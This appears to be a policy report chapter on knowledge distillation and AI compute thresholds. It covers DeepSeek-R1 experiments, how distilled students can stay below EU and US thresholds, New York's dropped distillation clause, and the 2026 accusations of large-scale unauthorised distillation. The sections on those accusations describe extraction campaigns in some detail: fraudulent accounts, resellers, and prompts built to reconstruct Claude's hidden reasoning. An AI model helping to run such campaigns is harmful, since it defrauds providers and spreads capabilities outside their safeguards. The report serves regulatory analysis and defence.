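Distillation requires access to the teacher's internals only when the student model learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can obtain its probabilities, reasoning and answers. A company that sells access to a closed model can withhold the first two, but it has to show customers the answers.

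A student model learns less from a teacher's answers alone than from answers that include the teacher's reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of language models in business, argues that a student trained without the reasoning can match the teacher's accuracy on typical questions and still fail on longer problems or new combinations of familiar ones. Because the student hasn't seen the intermediate steps, it may learn shortcuts that work only on questions like those in its training data.

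### How much reaches the student

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model R1, reports the best-known test of learning from written reasoning. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 training samples and fine-tuned several smaller open-weight models on them, with no reinforcement learning. It also trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher. The table compares the results as percentages of problems solved.

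| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| 32B student of R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 32B model trained by reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 1.5B student of R1 | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Distillation closed 78% of the gap between the reinforcement-learning model and R1 in competition mathematics and about two-thirds in programming, but only 43% in science. The contrast was sharper for the smallest student, which beat GPT-4o in mathematics with only 1.5 billion parameters but did much worse in science and programming. A method of working through problems seems to fit into a small model more easily than broad knowledge does.

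The fine-tuning took very little compute. R1 used about 8,800 tokens of reasoning on an average competition problem. If each of the 800,000 samples had 10,000 tokens, training a 32-billion-parameter student on all of them once would take about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than 1/6,000 of the European threshold. The student's ordinary pre-training had already used far more compute.

Small models may also be unable to develop such reasoning without distillation. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but their mathematics scores did not improve meaningfully, and their answers became repetitive as they grew longer. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics did better, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024, but a model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 55.5%. The two started from different base models, so the comparison is loose.

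DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that progress beyond existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. On that view, distillation mainly helps developers catch up. Catching up is still a problem for a regulator if the teacher already has the capability the law is meant to address.

### When distillation saves compute

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured the savings from distillation in pre-training. The researchers trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, with the students learning from the teachers' probabilities. They compared how well each student predicted new text with how well a model of the same size would have done after ordinary training.

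Distillation was more efficient than ordinary training under two conditions. First, the student's training had to be fairly short, because ordinary training catches up once a model has seen enough text. It catches up later for larger students. Second, the teacher had to exist already or have uses beyond training one student. If a developer trained a teacher for only one student and counted that computation, ordinary training always gave a better model.

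This second condition matters for evasion because a developer that builds a teacher only to keep its student under a threshold wastes compute and gets a worse student than it could have trained directly. Doing so reduces only the compute that is counted under the law.

A developer that used its compute efficiently for distillation would not hide much of it. For students above 10 billion parameters and total budgets above 10^25 FLOP, Busbridge and colleagues find it best to divide the compute equally between training the teacher, running the teacher and training the student. A rule that didn't count the teacher's training would miss a third of the total. It would miss far more if the developer already had a very large teacher built for other purposes.

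These are extrapolations from small models. The study also measures text prediction, so it does not cover the transfer of reasoning that DeepSeek tested. In DeepSeek's tests, a small amount of teacher output produced a large gain in particular skills.

### What students fail to learn

A stronger teacher doesn't always produce a stronger student, which researchers call the capacity gap. In Busbridge's experiments, better teachers were harder for students to imitate, and beyond some point improving the teacher made the student worse. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) connects this with earlier findings that small models often learn more from short, simple reasoning than from a large model's long reasoning. The gap may matter less in practice than such results suggest. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026)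 advises developers to check first that distillation improves the student at all and, if it does, to choose the better teacher when the available ones differ substantially.

Students may also learn a skill more narrowly than their teachers. *Probing to Refine* (2026) reports that distilled models are worse than their teachers at applying knowledge to unfamiliar problems. A student might correctly solve 5 − 2 = 3 but fail on the reverse problem, 3 + 2. The paper attributes this to training that rewards copying fixed outputs, and adds reinforcement learning to correct it. A developer could do the same, so this limits simple imitation more than what the student can eventually do.

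The teacher's competence also limits distillation. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) describes a method that identifies a student's mistakes on each problem and has a teacher write corrections suited to them. With students of 7 and 8 billion parameters, it achieved the best average accuracy of the methods compared. But when the teacher could not solve a problem, the method dropped it from the training data.

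These results are only indirect evidence about dangerous capabilities, because the tests cover mathematics, programming and general science. Finding flaws in software resembles the programming tasks on which the models distilled from R1 did well, and a computer can often check the result. Helping someone make a biological weapon depends more on specialised knowledge, where the distilled models lagged further behind. A science exam score is weak evidence either way, because giving practical help also involves planning and correcting mistakes in a laboratory.

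Hinton's experiment with the missing 3s suggests that a developer who removes dangerous topics from the teacher's material might still pass on some related knowledge through the teacher's probabilities. However, recognising digits is a very simple task, and a student trained only on written answers gets much less of this indirect information. Busbridge and colleagues also mention that small, capable models are cheap to run, which would help someone produce targeted misinformation on a large scale.

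### A worked account

Suppose a developer has a teacher with 200 billion active parameters that took 10^26 FLOP to train. It uses the teacher to write 500 billion tokens of text. It then trains a student with 30 billion active parameters on 5 trillion tokens, which include the teacher's text. The full computation has three parts:

C ≈ 6N_S D_S + 2N_T G + 6N_T D_T

N_S and N_T are the number of active parameters in the student and the teacher, D_S and D_T are the number of tokens each was trained on, and G is the number of tokens the teacher generated.

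| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the student: 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12) | 9 × 10^23 |
| Generating the teacher's text: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^11) | 2 × 10^23 |
| **Student's total with generation included** | **1.1 × 10^24** |
| Training the teacher, outside the total | 10^26 |

If the generated text is private, the student's total under the Commission's guidelines is about a ninth of the European threshold and a ninetieth of the American one. California's counting clause does not mention generation, so the total there might be only 9 × 10^23. If the developer had to count the teacher's training as well, the total would be about 1.01 × 10^26, above both thresholds.

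The total stays below 10^25 FLOP even with a stricter count of generation. If the developer discarded nine-tenths of the teacher's output, generation would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the total would rise to 2.9 × 10^24. The total would be the same if the teacher computed probabilities for all 5 trillion tokens. The teacher would have to generate nearly 23 trillion tokens to bring the total to 10^25.

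A student with a low compute total may be less capable than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of up to ten. They base this largely on students that are several times smaller than their teachers, such as TinyBERT, a language model 7.5 times smaller than Google's BERT. But smaller students are often weaker. When Pistillo and Villalobos compare models with equal performance, the best distilled ones use 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

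With savings in this range, the student in the account would match an ordinary model trained with 2.8 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That amount of compute is at most slightly above the European threshold and well below the American one. A developer with a suitable teacher could stay under a threshold and still match the general capability of a model trained with 2.5 to 10 times the compute the threshold allows. For particular skills, such as R1's mathematical reasoning, the saving could be much larger.

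Adding the teacher's full training compute to every student's total would count the same compute many times. If a hundred developers each trained a small model on text from a teacher that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, each would have to report more than 10^26 FLOP, although only one run of that size had taken place. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid the double counting, but nobody can know in advance how many students there will be.

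### A teacher that never leaves the laboratory

Pistillo and Villalobos describe an "incognito" teacher, the developer's largest model, which stays inside the company while the developer sells the student. They wrote when the federal executive order was still the main American rule. State laws passed since then cover the teacher at least in part.

If training the teacher took slightly more than 10^26 operations, its developer counts as a frontier developer under California law from the moment training begins, and will count as one under New York law once that state's law takes effect in January. Neither definition depends on releasing the model. The developer must report critical safety incidents, and New York's reporting form will include a question about whether an incident involved internal use.

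The heavier duties of a large frontier developer also apply to the teacher. The developer's safety framework must cover the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. Its regular summaries of internal risks, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes as confidential, would include any assessment of the teacher. The developer must file New York's disclosure statement even if it never sells access, and Illinois's law should also apply because its test doesn't depend on release.

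None of these laws would require a public report on the teacher. Developers must publish a transparency report only when they deploy a model, which New York's amended law defines as making it available to a third party. The student is below the threshold, so releasing it triggers no report either. The state would know that the company had trained a frontier model and might receive a summary of the internal risks, but the company would not have to tell anyone what the student it was selling could do.

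A company with less than $500 million in revenue would have to disclose even less. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a 10^26 training run costs about $100 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) notes that many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing. Such a company would not have to tell the state anything about its teacher model except in incident reports, though it could not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

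It is less certain whether the EU's AI Act covers a teacher model that is used only internally. The Act's duties fall on providers that place a model on the market. Recital 97 says these duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others, as long as its use doesn't affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that a teacher is essential to a product made from its outputs. The developer could answer that customers use only the student, which runs without the teacher. The Commission could also classify the student as having systemic risk, if it had reason to examine that model.

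Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that a law could cover every student model whose teacher exceeds the threshold, however little compute the student used. Alternatively, it could lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 FLOP in Europe and 10^25 in the United States. The European threshold would then barely cover the student model described above, and the American one would still miss it. They thought this manageable because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2024, but they acknowledge that cheap distillation could increase the number of developers covered.

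### New York's distillation clause

New York passed a version of the first remedy. The original RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined two kinds of "frontier model". Paragraph (a) covered models trained using more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of over $100 million. Paragraph (b) covered models produced by "applying knowledge distillation" to a paragraph (a) model, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

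The act defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Four cases show what this definition covered.

Suppose company A distils a frontier model into a smaller one, and company B uses A's model to train a third. A's model could be a frontier model under paragraph (b), but that paragraph counted only teachers that met paragraph (a). B's model would therefore fall outside the clause, even if it kept most of the original teacher's ability.

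A teacher model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations did not count, and neither did one that passed 10^26 but cost less than $100 million to train. As computing became cheaper, more teachers would have fallen below the cost threshold. R1 was also far below the compute threshold. By DeepSeek's published figures, its base model has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

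**Mixed data.** In the worked account, the teacher generated a tenth of the student's training text. The clause set no minimum share, so a tenth, or even a thousandth, might be enough to count as distillation. A developer that collected text from the web could have used a frontier model's output without knowing it. A court might have read "applying" distillation to mean doing so deliberately, but the act did not say so. The court might also have asked whether the teacher's text caused the student's similar capabilities, which would be hard to establish without retraining the student on other data.

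To determine the student's legal status, its developer needed to know the teacher's compute and its cost. Companies that sell access to closed models seldom publish either figure. Epoch AI's estimates put Grok-3 above 10^26 FLOP and GPT-5 below it, so students trained in the same way on the two models' outputs could have had different legal status. The act did not require the teacher's owner to disclose the figures, and it set no presumption for cases where they were uncertain.

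Other parts of the definition were narrow too. "Supervised" learning covers fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, as in DeepSeek's experiment, but probably not reinforcement learning in which the teacher only grades the student's attempts. The teacher had to be "larger", but Busbridge and colleagues also trained students larger than their teachers, and some students outperformed their teachers. The student also had to have similar capabilities to its teacher, which excluded one that matched its teacher in only one dangerous field, unless a court considered that field alone.

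The cost floor excluded student models that were cheap to train. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million would pay for about 5 × 10^24. The student in the account would cost less than $1 million to train. The act counted only the cost of the "final training run", so the developer could probably also leave out the cost of generating the teacher's text.

The act imposed duties only on "large developers", which had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. It did not bind a company whose only frontier model was a student model that cost $6 million.

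### Why New York removed it

The journalist Issie Lapowsky reported in Transformer in December 2025 that the clause was meant to keep companies such as DeepSeek, which had reportedly trained its models on the output of larger ones, under New York's rules. Lapowsky also reported that Governor Hochul had proposed replacing the act with California's wording. "They just let China off the hook," one anonymous source said of the proposal.

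Hochul signed the original act that month after the legislature agreed to rewrite it. The replacement, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the old article and has no distillation clause. Cooley confirms that the amendments removed that clause and the $100 million cost test for frontier models. The replacement counts "material modifications" to an earlier model, but a developer that trains a separate student model on a teacher's text has not modified the teacher.

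In her approval memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine quotes, Hochul objected in general terms that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That criticism fits the distillation clause well, but the quoted passage does not mention it. The simplest explanation is that New York dropped the clause because it adopted California's definitions, which do not include distillation, as DLA Piper's *The RAISE Act* (2025) notes.

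In the campaign against the bill, the AI Alliance, which promotes open-source AI, argued that the developer of an open model would have to assess the risks of every smaller model that other people distilled from it. This objection concerned the duties of the teacher's developer. The original act required large developers to test whether a frontier model could help create another one in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. But the clause on students placed its duties on whoever trained the student.

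The rewrite also narrowed the rules for unreleased teachers by excluding internal use from the definition of "deploy". The original definition included using a frontier model, except to train or develop that same model. A developer that used its teacher to write training data for a different model therefore arguably deployed the teacher, and would have needed a safety protocol first.

DeepSeek would have come under the original act only if it had spent more than $100 million on models that met the definition, and New York would have had to prove which models DeepSeek had distilled. The clause was much better suited to a large American laboratory distilling its own frontier model. Such a laboratory knows how much compute it used to train the teacher, has records of the data the teacher generated, and has probably already spent more than $100 million. If it spent over $5 million on a student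 with similar capabilities, the original act would have required a safety protocol before release. Under the amended law, it can release the same student without publishing anything about the student's risks, provided the student's own training stays within 10^26 operations.

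## Distillation without permission, 2024 to 2026

A developer can also distil a competitor's model without permission. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government accused several Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. The accusations matter for compute thresholds because some of these companies built strong models with training runs well below 10^25 FLOP.

### The accusations and the replies

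OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026. It accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities" of American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees getting round its access restrictions. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI also said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically for distillation.

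Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies relied on resellers, which mixed the companies' requests with those of unrelated customers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
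|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, programming, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming, tool use |

Anthropic traced some of the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

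Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with all three companies and argues in the same post for export controls on chips. It also did not publish the records behind its attributions. But OpenAI described similar conduct by DeepSeek, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming a culprit.

The US government took up the accusation in April, when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, sent federal agencies a memo about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", most of them based in China, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July he accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its own Kimi K3, according to Johnson's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026).

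The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint advisory issued on 8 September by the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

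Some of the advisory's details are unreliable. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released more than six months after R1. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to use it. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they make the lists a poor guide to which models were used to train which.

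China rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", and the ministry urged Washington to stop making unfounded accusations, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry said the claims had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports.

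The companies have said much less. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press in September. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's claims when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* in February.

### How much text the companies obtained

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges amount to 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites his estimate and compares it with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for the supervised fine-tuning of R1. CNAS argues that even a third of the extracted text would exceed the DeepSeek figure "by orders of magnitude".

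This overstates the difference. A third of Lambert's estimate is 50 billion to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning set. The three companies also took unequal shares, so the next table divides the tokens in proportion to each company's exchanges, assuming exchanges were equally long. It compares each share with R1's fine-tuning set and with the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pre-trained its base model.

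| Company | Estimated tokens | Relative to R1's fine-tuning set | Relative to DeepSeek's pre-training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 1.4–3.6 billion | 0.2–0.6 times | About 0.01–0.02% |
| Moonshot AI | 31–82 billion | 5–13 times | 0.2–0.6% |
| MiniMax | 118–314 billion | 18–49 times | 0.8–2.1% |

DeepSeek, the company that has attracted the most attention, therefore took less text from Claude than it used to fine-tune R1. MiniMax took enough for many fine-tuning sets. None of the companies took more than a small fraction of what a large model needs for pre-training. But the figures cover only what one provider detected, and the companies may have obtained much more from other providers.

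The volume of data is also a poor measure of its value. DeepSeek's experiments with R1 as a teacher showed that 800,000 samples could greatly improve a small model's performance in mathematics. Those samples contained R1's complete reasoning, whereas many American companies now hide their models' full reasoning. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning too. A student model may learn less from such reconstructions than from the original reasoning.

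DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, using it as a reward model for reinforcement learning. A grade takes only a few tokens but can determine what the student model learns from a long attempt of its own, so counting tokens would understate Claude's contribution here.

### Whether distillation is the core of their strategy

The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. CNAS similarly argues that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for capable firms in a fiercely competitive market to invest so much in something that didn't work. It adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on shortcuts, and that China has few firms selling the expert-written training data that American laboratories buy. This is good evidence that the companies find distillation useful, but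 much weaker evidence that they need it, since a company will also invest in a method that saves it a few months.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many people in Washington would like to believe. Distillation helps laboratories get a model to start reasoning, but R1's efficiency gains came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot itself developed its method for coordinating many AI agents. Stopping the campaigns would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

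American officials have also described the limits of distillation. Kratsios' April memo said that distilled products could appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that companies that distil American models "can never get ahead of us". If distillation mainly copies existing skills, it can be central to how a Chinese laboratory keeps up and still account for little of the laboratory's new work.

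The most direct way to settle the dispute would be to train the same base model twice, once with the American outputs and once without. As CNAS points out, outsiders have neither the base model nor the company's own data, and the distilled text is spread across several American providers. A full-scale comparison would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Benchmark scores can't establish whether Chinese developers distilled American models. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles. This pattern would be expected if their developers had distilled the skills that are easiest to extract, but also if they had concentrated on the skills customers pay for.

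CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments, which could at least measure how much a given amount of teacher output improves a student model. American providers could also compare their logs with the models released afterwards. Anthropic knows which skills MiniMax was targeting before it released its model. If the finished model improved sharply in those skills and little elsewhere, that would support the agencies' view, though MiniMax might have been working on the same skills by other means.

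### The students' training compute

The agencies name both R1 and Kimi K2 as products of distillation. Training R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including post-training. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both totals are less than half the European threshold and less than a twentieth of the American one.

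Counting the teacher's computation would hardly change this. If the teacher had 200 billion active parameters and generated all 400 billion tokens of Lambert's upper estimate for a single student, that would take 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 5% of K2's total. The Commission's guidelines call for counting this computation, but the student's developer doesn't know a closed teacher's size, and reporting the figure would mean admitting to the unauthorised use.

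Newer models may be larger. Kimi K3 would have crossed the European threshold if Moonshot trained it with about three and a half times as much compute as K2, a plausible increase for a successor. To cross the American threshold, it would have needed more than 33 times as much compute as K2.

How much distillation weakens a compute threshold depends on how much more compute the company would have needed without the teacher. Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, told Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, that China can follow American companies for 5 to 10% of their spending. That would make it 10 to 20 times cheaper, but this is a politician's figure for cost rather than compute, and the article gives no calculation.

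Pistillo and Villalobos found a better-supported range of 2.5 to 10 times for distilled models. Applied to R1, it would make 4 × 10^24 FLOP equivalent to between 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP of ordinary training. Even if R1 depended on distillation as heavily as those models did, that figure would be at or above the European threshold but still well below the American one.

### Bills and sanctions against distillation

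Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, on 15 April 2026. Its stated purpose is to stop foreign adversaries from extracting key features of "closed-source, American-owned artificial intelligence models". The State Department would regularly assess extraction campaigns and publish a list of those responsible. The president could freeze their assets, and the committee that controls the Entity List would have to decide whether to add them to it. Americans need a licence to supply controlled goods to the foreign organisations on the Entity List.

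The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) that carrying out the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

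Critics say the bill relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service, which are private contracts that companies can change at will. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), these critics would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it lists. Fedasiuk similarly would sanction large-scale fraud but not distillation itself. Every AI laboratory uses distillation, and any customer who can see a model's answers can turn them into training data.

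The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill from October sponsored by Harrigan and the Democrat George Whitesides, has no penalties. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance on preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models.

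Bessent threatened Chinese laboratories with sanctions in July, but by mid-October the government had put none of them on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Listing them might not cut off their access to American models, because, according to CNAS, the Commerce Department does not treat answering a request to a model as supplying a controlled item. CNAS recommends that the president issue an emergency order banning model access for named companies, and that Congress pass a second bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the Commerce Department power over remote access.

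### Customer checks by model providers

In the meantime, providers' main defence is knowing who uses their models. Anthropic has tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which it found were the types most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. It also looks for coordinated accounts that together send many thousands of requests of the same narrow kind. According to Zhou, in October it limited customers' ability to edit earlier parts of a conversation because such edits could help them extract reasoning. The NSA, CISA and FBI also advise companies that suspect distillation to alter their answers subtly to make them less useful as training data. Any customer wrongly suspected would then get worse answers too.

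If a distillation campaign spreads its requests over several companies, no provider sees all of them. Some requests also reach a model through a cloud company that has promised not to show customers' inputs to the model's developer. CNAS proposes a shared database of coded signals that would let companies recognise the same prompts without revealing their content. It also asks the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to confirm that such sharing is legal.

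Customer checks have no effect on a company that buys other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this route elusive. The checks also cannot stop the model's skills from spreading further. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has acquired them, others can freely distil its model.

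### What the student's developer still owes

These measures protect the owner of the teacher model. Whether they apply depends on who developed the student model and how that developer gained access to the teacher, not on what the student can do. None of them covers an American company that distils its own frontier model, a customer that uses the distillation tools OpenAI sells, or a foreign company that distils only open-weight models, even if the resulting model is just as dangerous.

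The measures also do not require the student's developer to register the model or assess its risks. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. If so, an assessment would be especially useful, but Anthropic's post includes no tests of the claim. Sanctions could make registration less likely, because a company shut out of the American market has little reason to file documents there.

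A foreign developer may have no obligations under the threshold laws. Training K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, which would not make Moonshot a frontier developer in California or New York. The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, but K2 falls below the threshold for notifying the Commission. If a later model crossed that threshold, Moonshot would have to notify the Commission only if it offered the model in Europe.

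Better customer checks can still support a threshold indirectly. A company that loses access to a strong teacher model has to use more of its own compute to reach the same capability, which brings it closer to the threshold. The investigations could also help the Commission use its power to classify smaller models as having systemic risk. A public finding that a company trained a model on millions of answers from Claude would be a good reason to examine that model, whatever its compute total.

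## Adding capability to open-weight models

A company that continues training an open-weight model starts with everything the original developer's compute produced, unlike a company that distils a teacher model. It may therefore need little compute of its own to reach a capability that took another developer a very large training run.

A law on open-weight models has to specify when a modified model becomes a new one and who is then responsible for it. Erben and colleagues leave the first question open, and observe that frequent updates make it increasingly hard to tell a new model from a modified one.

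### What later training adds

At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos cited an estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The share has since grown. The table shows fine-tuning both as a share of the total and relative to the base model. European rules use the second measure.

| Model | Later training as a share of the total | Relative to the base model |
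|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, supervised fine-tuning only | About 1% | About 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 20% | 25% |
| Composer 2 (2026) | About 75% | 300% |
| Composer 2.5 (2026) | 85% | 567% |

Composer 2 and 2.5 are programming models that the software company Cursor built on another company's base, so their figures may be unusually high. But experiments also suggest that the best share for reinforcement learning grows with the budget. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) fits a formula to small training runs and uses it to find the best split of a fixed budget between pre-training and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million. Leading models are more than a thousand times larger, so the trend may not hold for them.

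Researchers disagree about whether later training creates abilities or only brings out those a model already has. Pistillo and Villalobos say it is generally accepted that fine-tuning mostly modulates general capabilities, and they cite studies that found it makes few fundamental changes to a model's internal workings. They also show large gains in narrow tasks, such as mathematics, from fine-tuning that used less than 10% of the original compute.

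One way to test whether reinforcement learning adds capability is to let a model attempt each problem several times and count a success if any attempt is right. If the training only made the model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find, its average score would rise but this best-of-several score would not. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that both scores rose throughout training, which suggests that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, at least in programming.

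Whether further training adds an ability or brings out one the model already had matters less to a regulator than to a scientist. In DeepSeek's paper on R1, reinforcement learning alone raised the base model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 71.0%. Even if the ability was present in the base model, few users could have accessed it.

### Composer 2 and its Chinese base model

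Cursor released Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying whose model it was built on. After users noticed references to Moonshot's Kimi models, Cursor confirmed that the base was Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base accounted for about a quarter of Composer 2's total compute. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026).

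The technical report confirms the base model and describes two stages of further training. Cursor first continued pre-training the model on a large data set of mostly code. It then applied reinforcement learning in simulated versions of its product, where the model edited files, ran commands and searched code.

In May, Cursor trained Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. *Introducing Composer 2.5* says it used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. Because the two models share a base, the difference between them comes entirely from what Cursor did afterwards. The scores below are from *Composer*, Cursor's web page for the product.

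| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 82.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 77.8% |

Composer 2.5 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one of these programming tests but was well behind on the other. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of programming agents.

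Cursor has not published its compute in FLOP, but the shares of compute allow a rough estimate. Kimi K2, from which Moonshot developed K2.5, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* describes a chart in which K2 and the further work on K2.5 each make up 7.5% of Composer 2.5's compute. That would put K2.5 at 6 × 10^24 FLOP and Composer 2.5 at 4 × 10^25. If K2.5 made up a quarter of Composer 2's compute, Composer 2 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor supplied 1.8 × 10^25.

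These totals could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since "about a quarter" is imprecise and Cursor doesn't say how it counted. But even if Robinson's quarter referred only to K2's 3 × 10^24 FLOP, Composer 2 would still come to 1.2 × 10^25. So another company has probably turned a base model below the European threshold into a model above it. Both versions of Composer are well below the American threshold.

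### The European one-third rule

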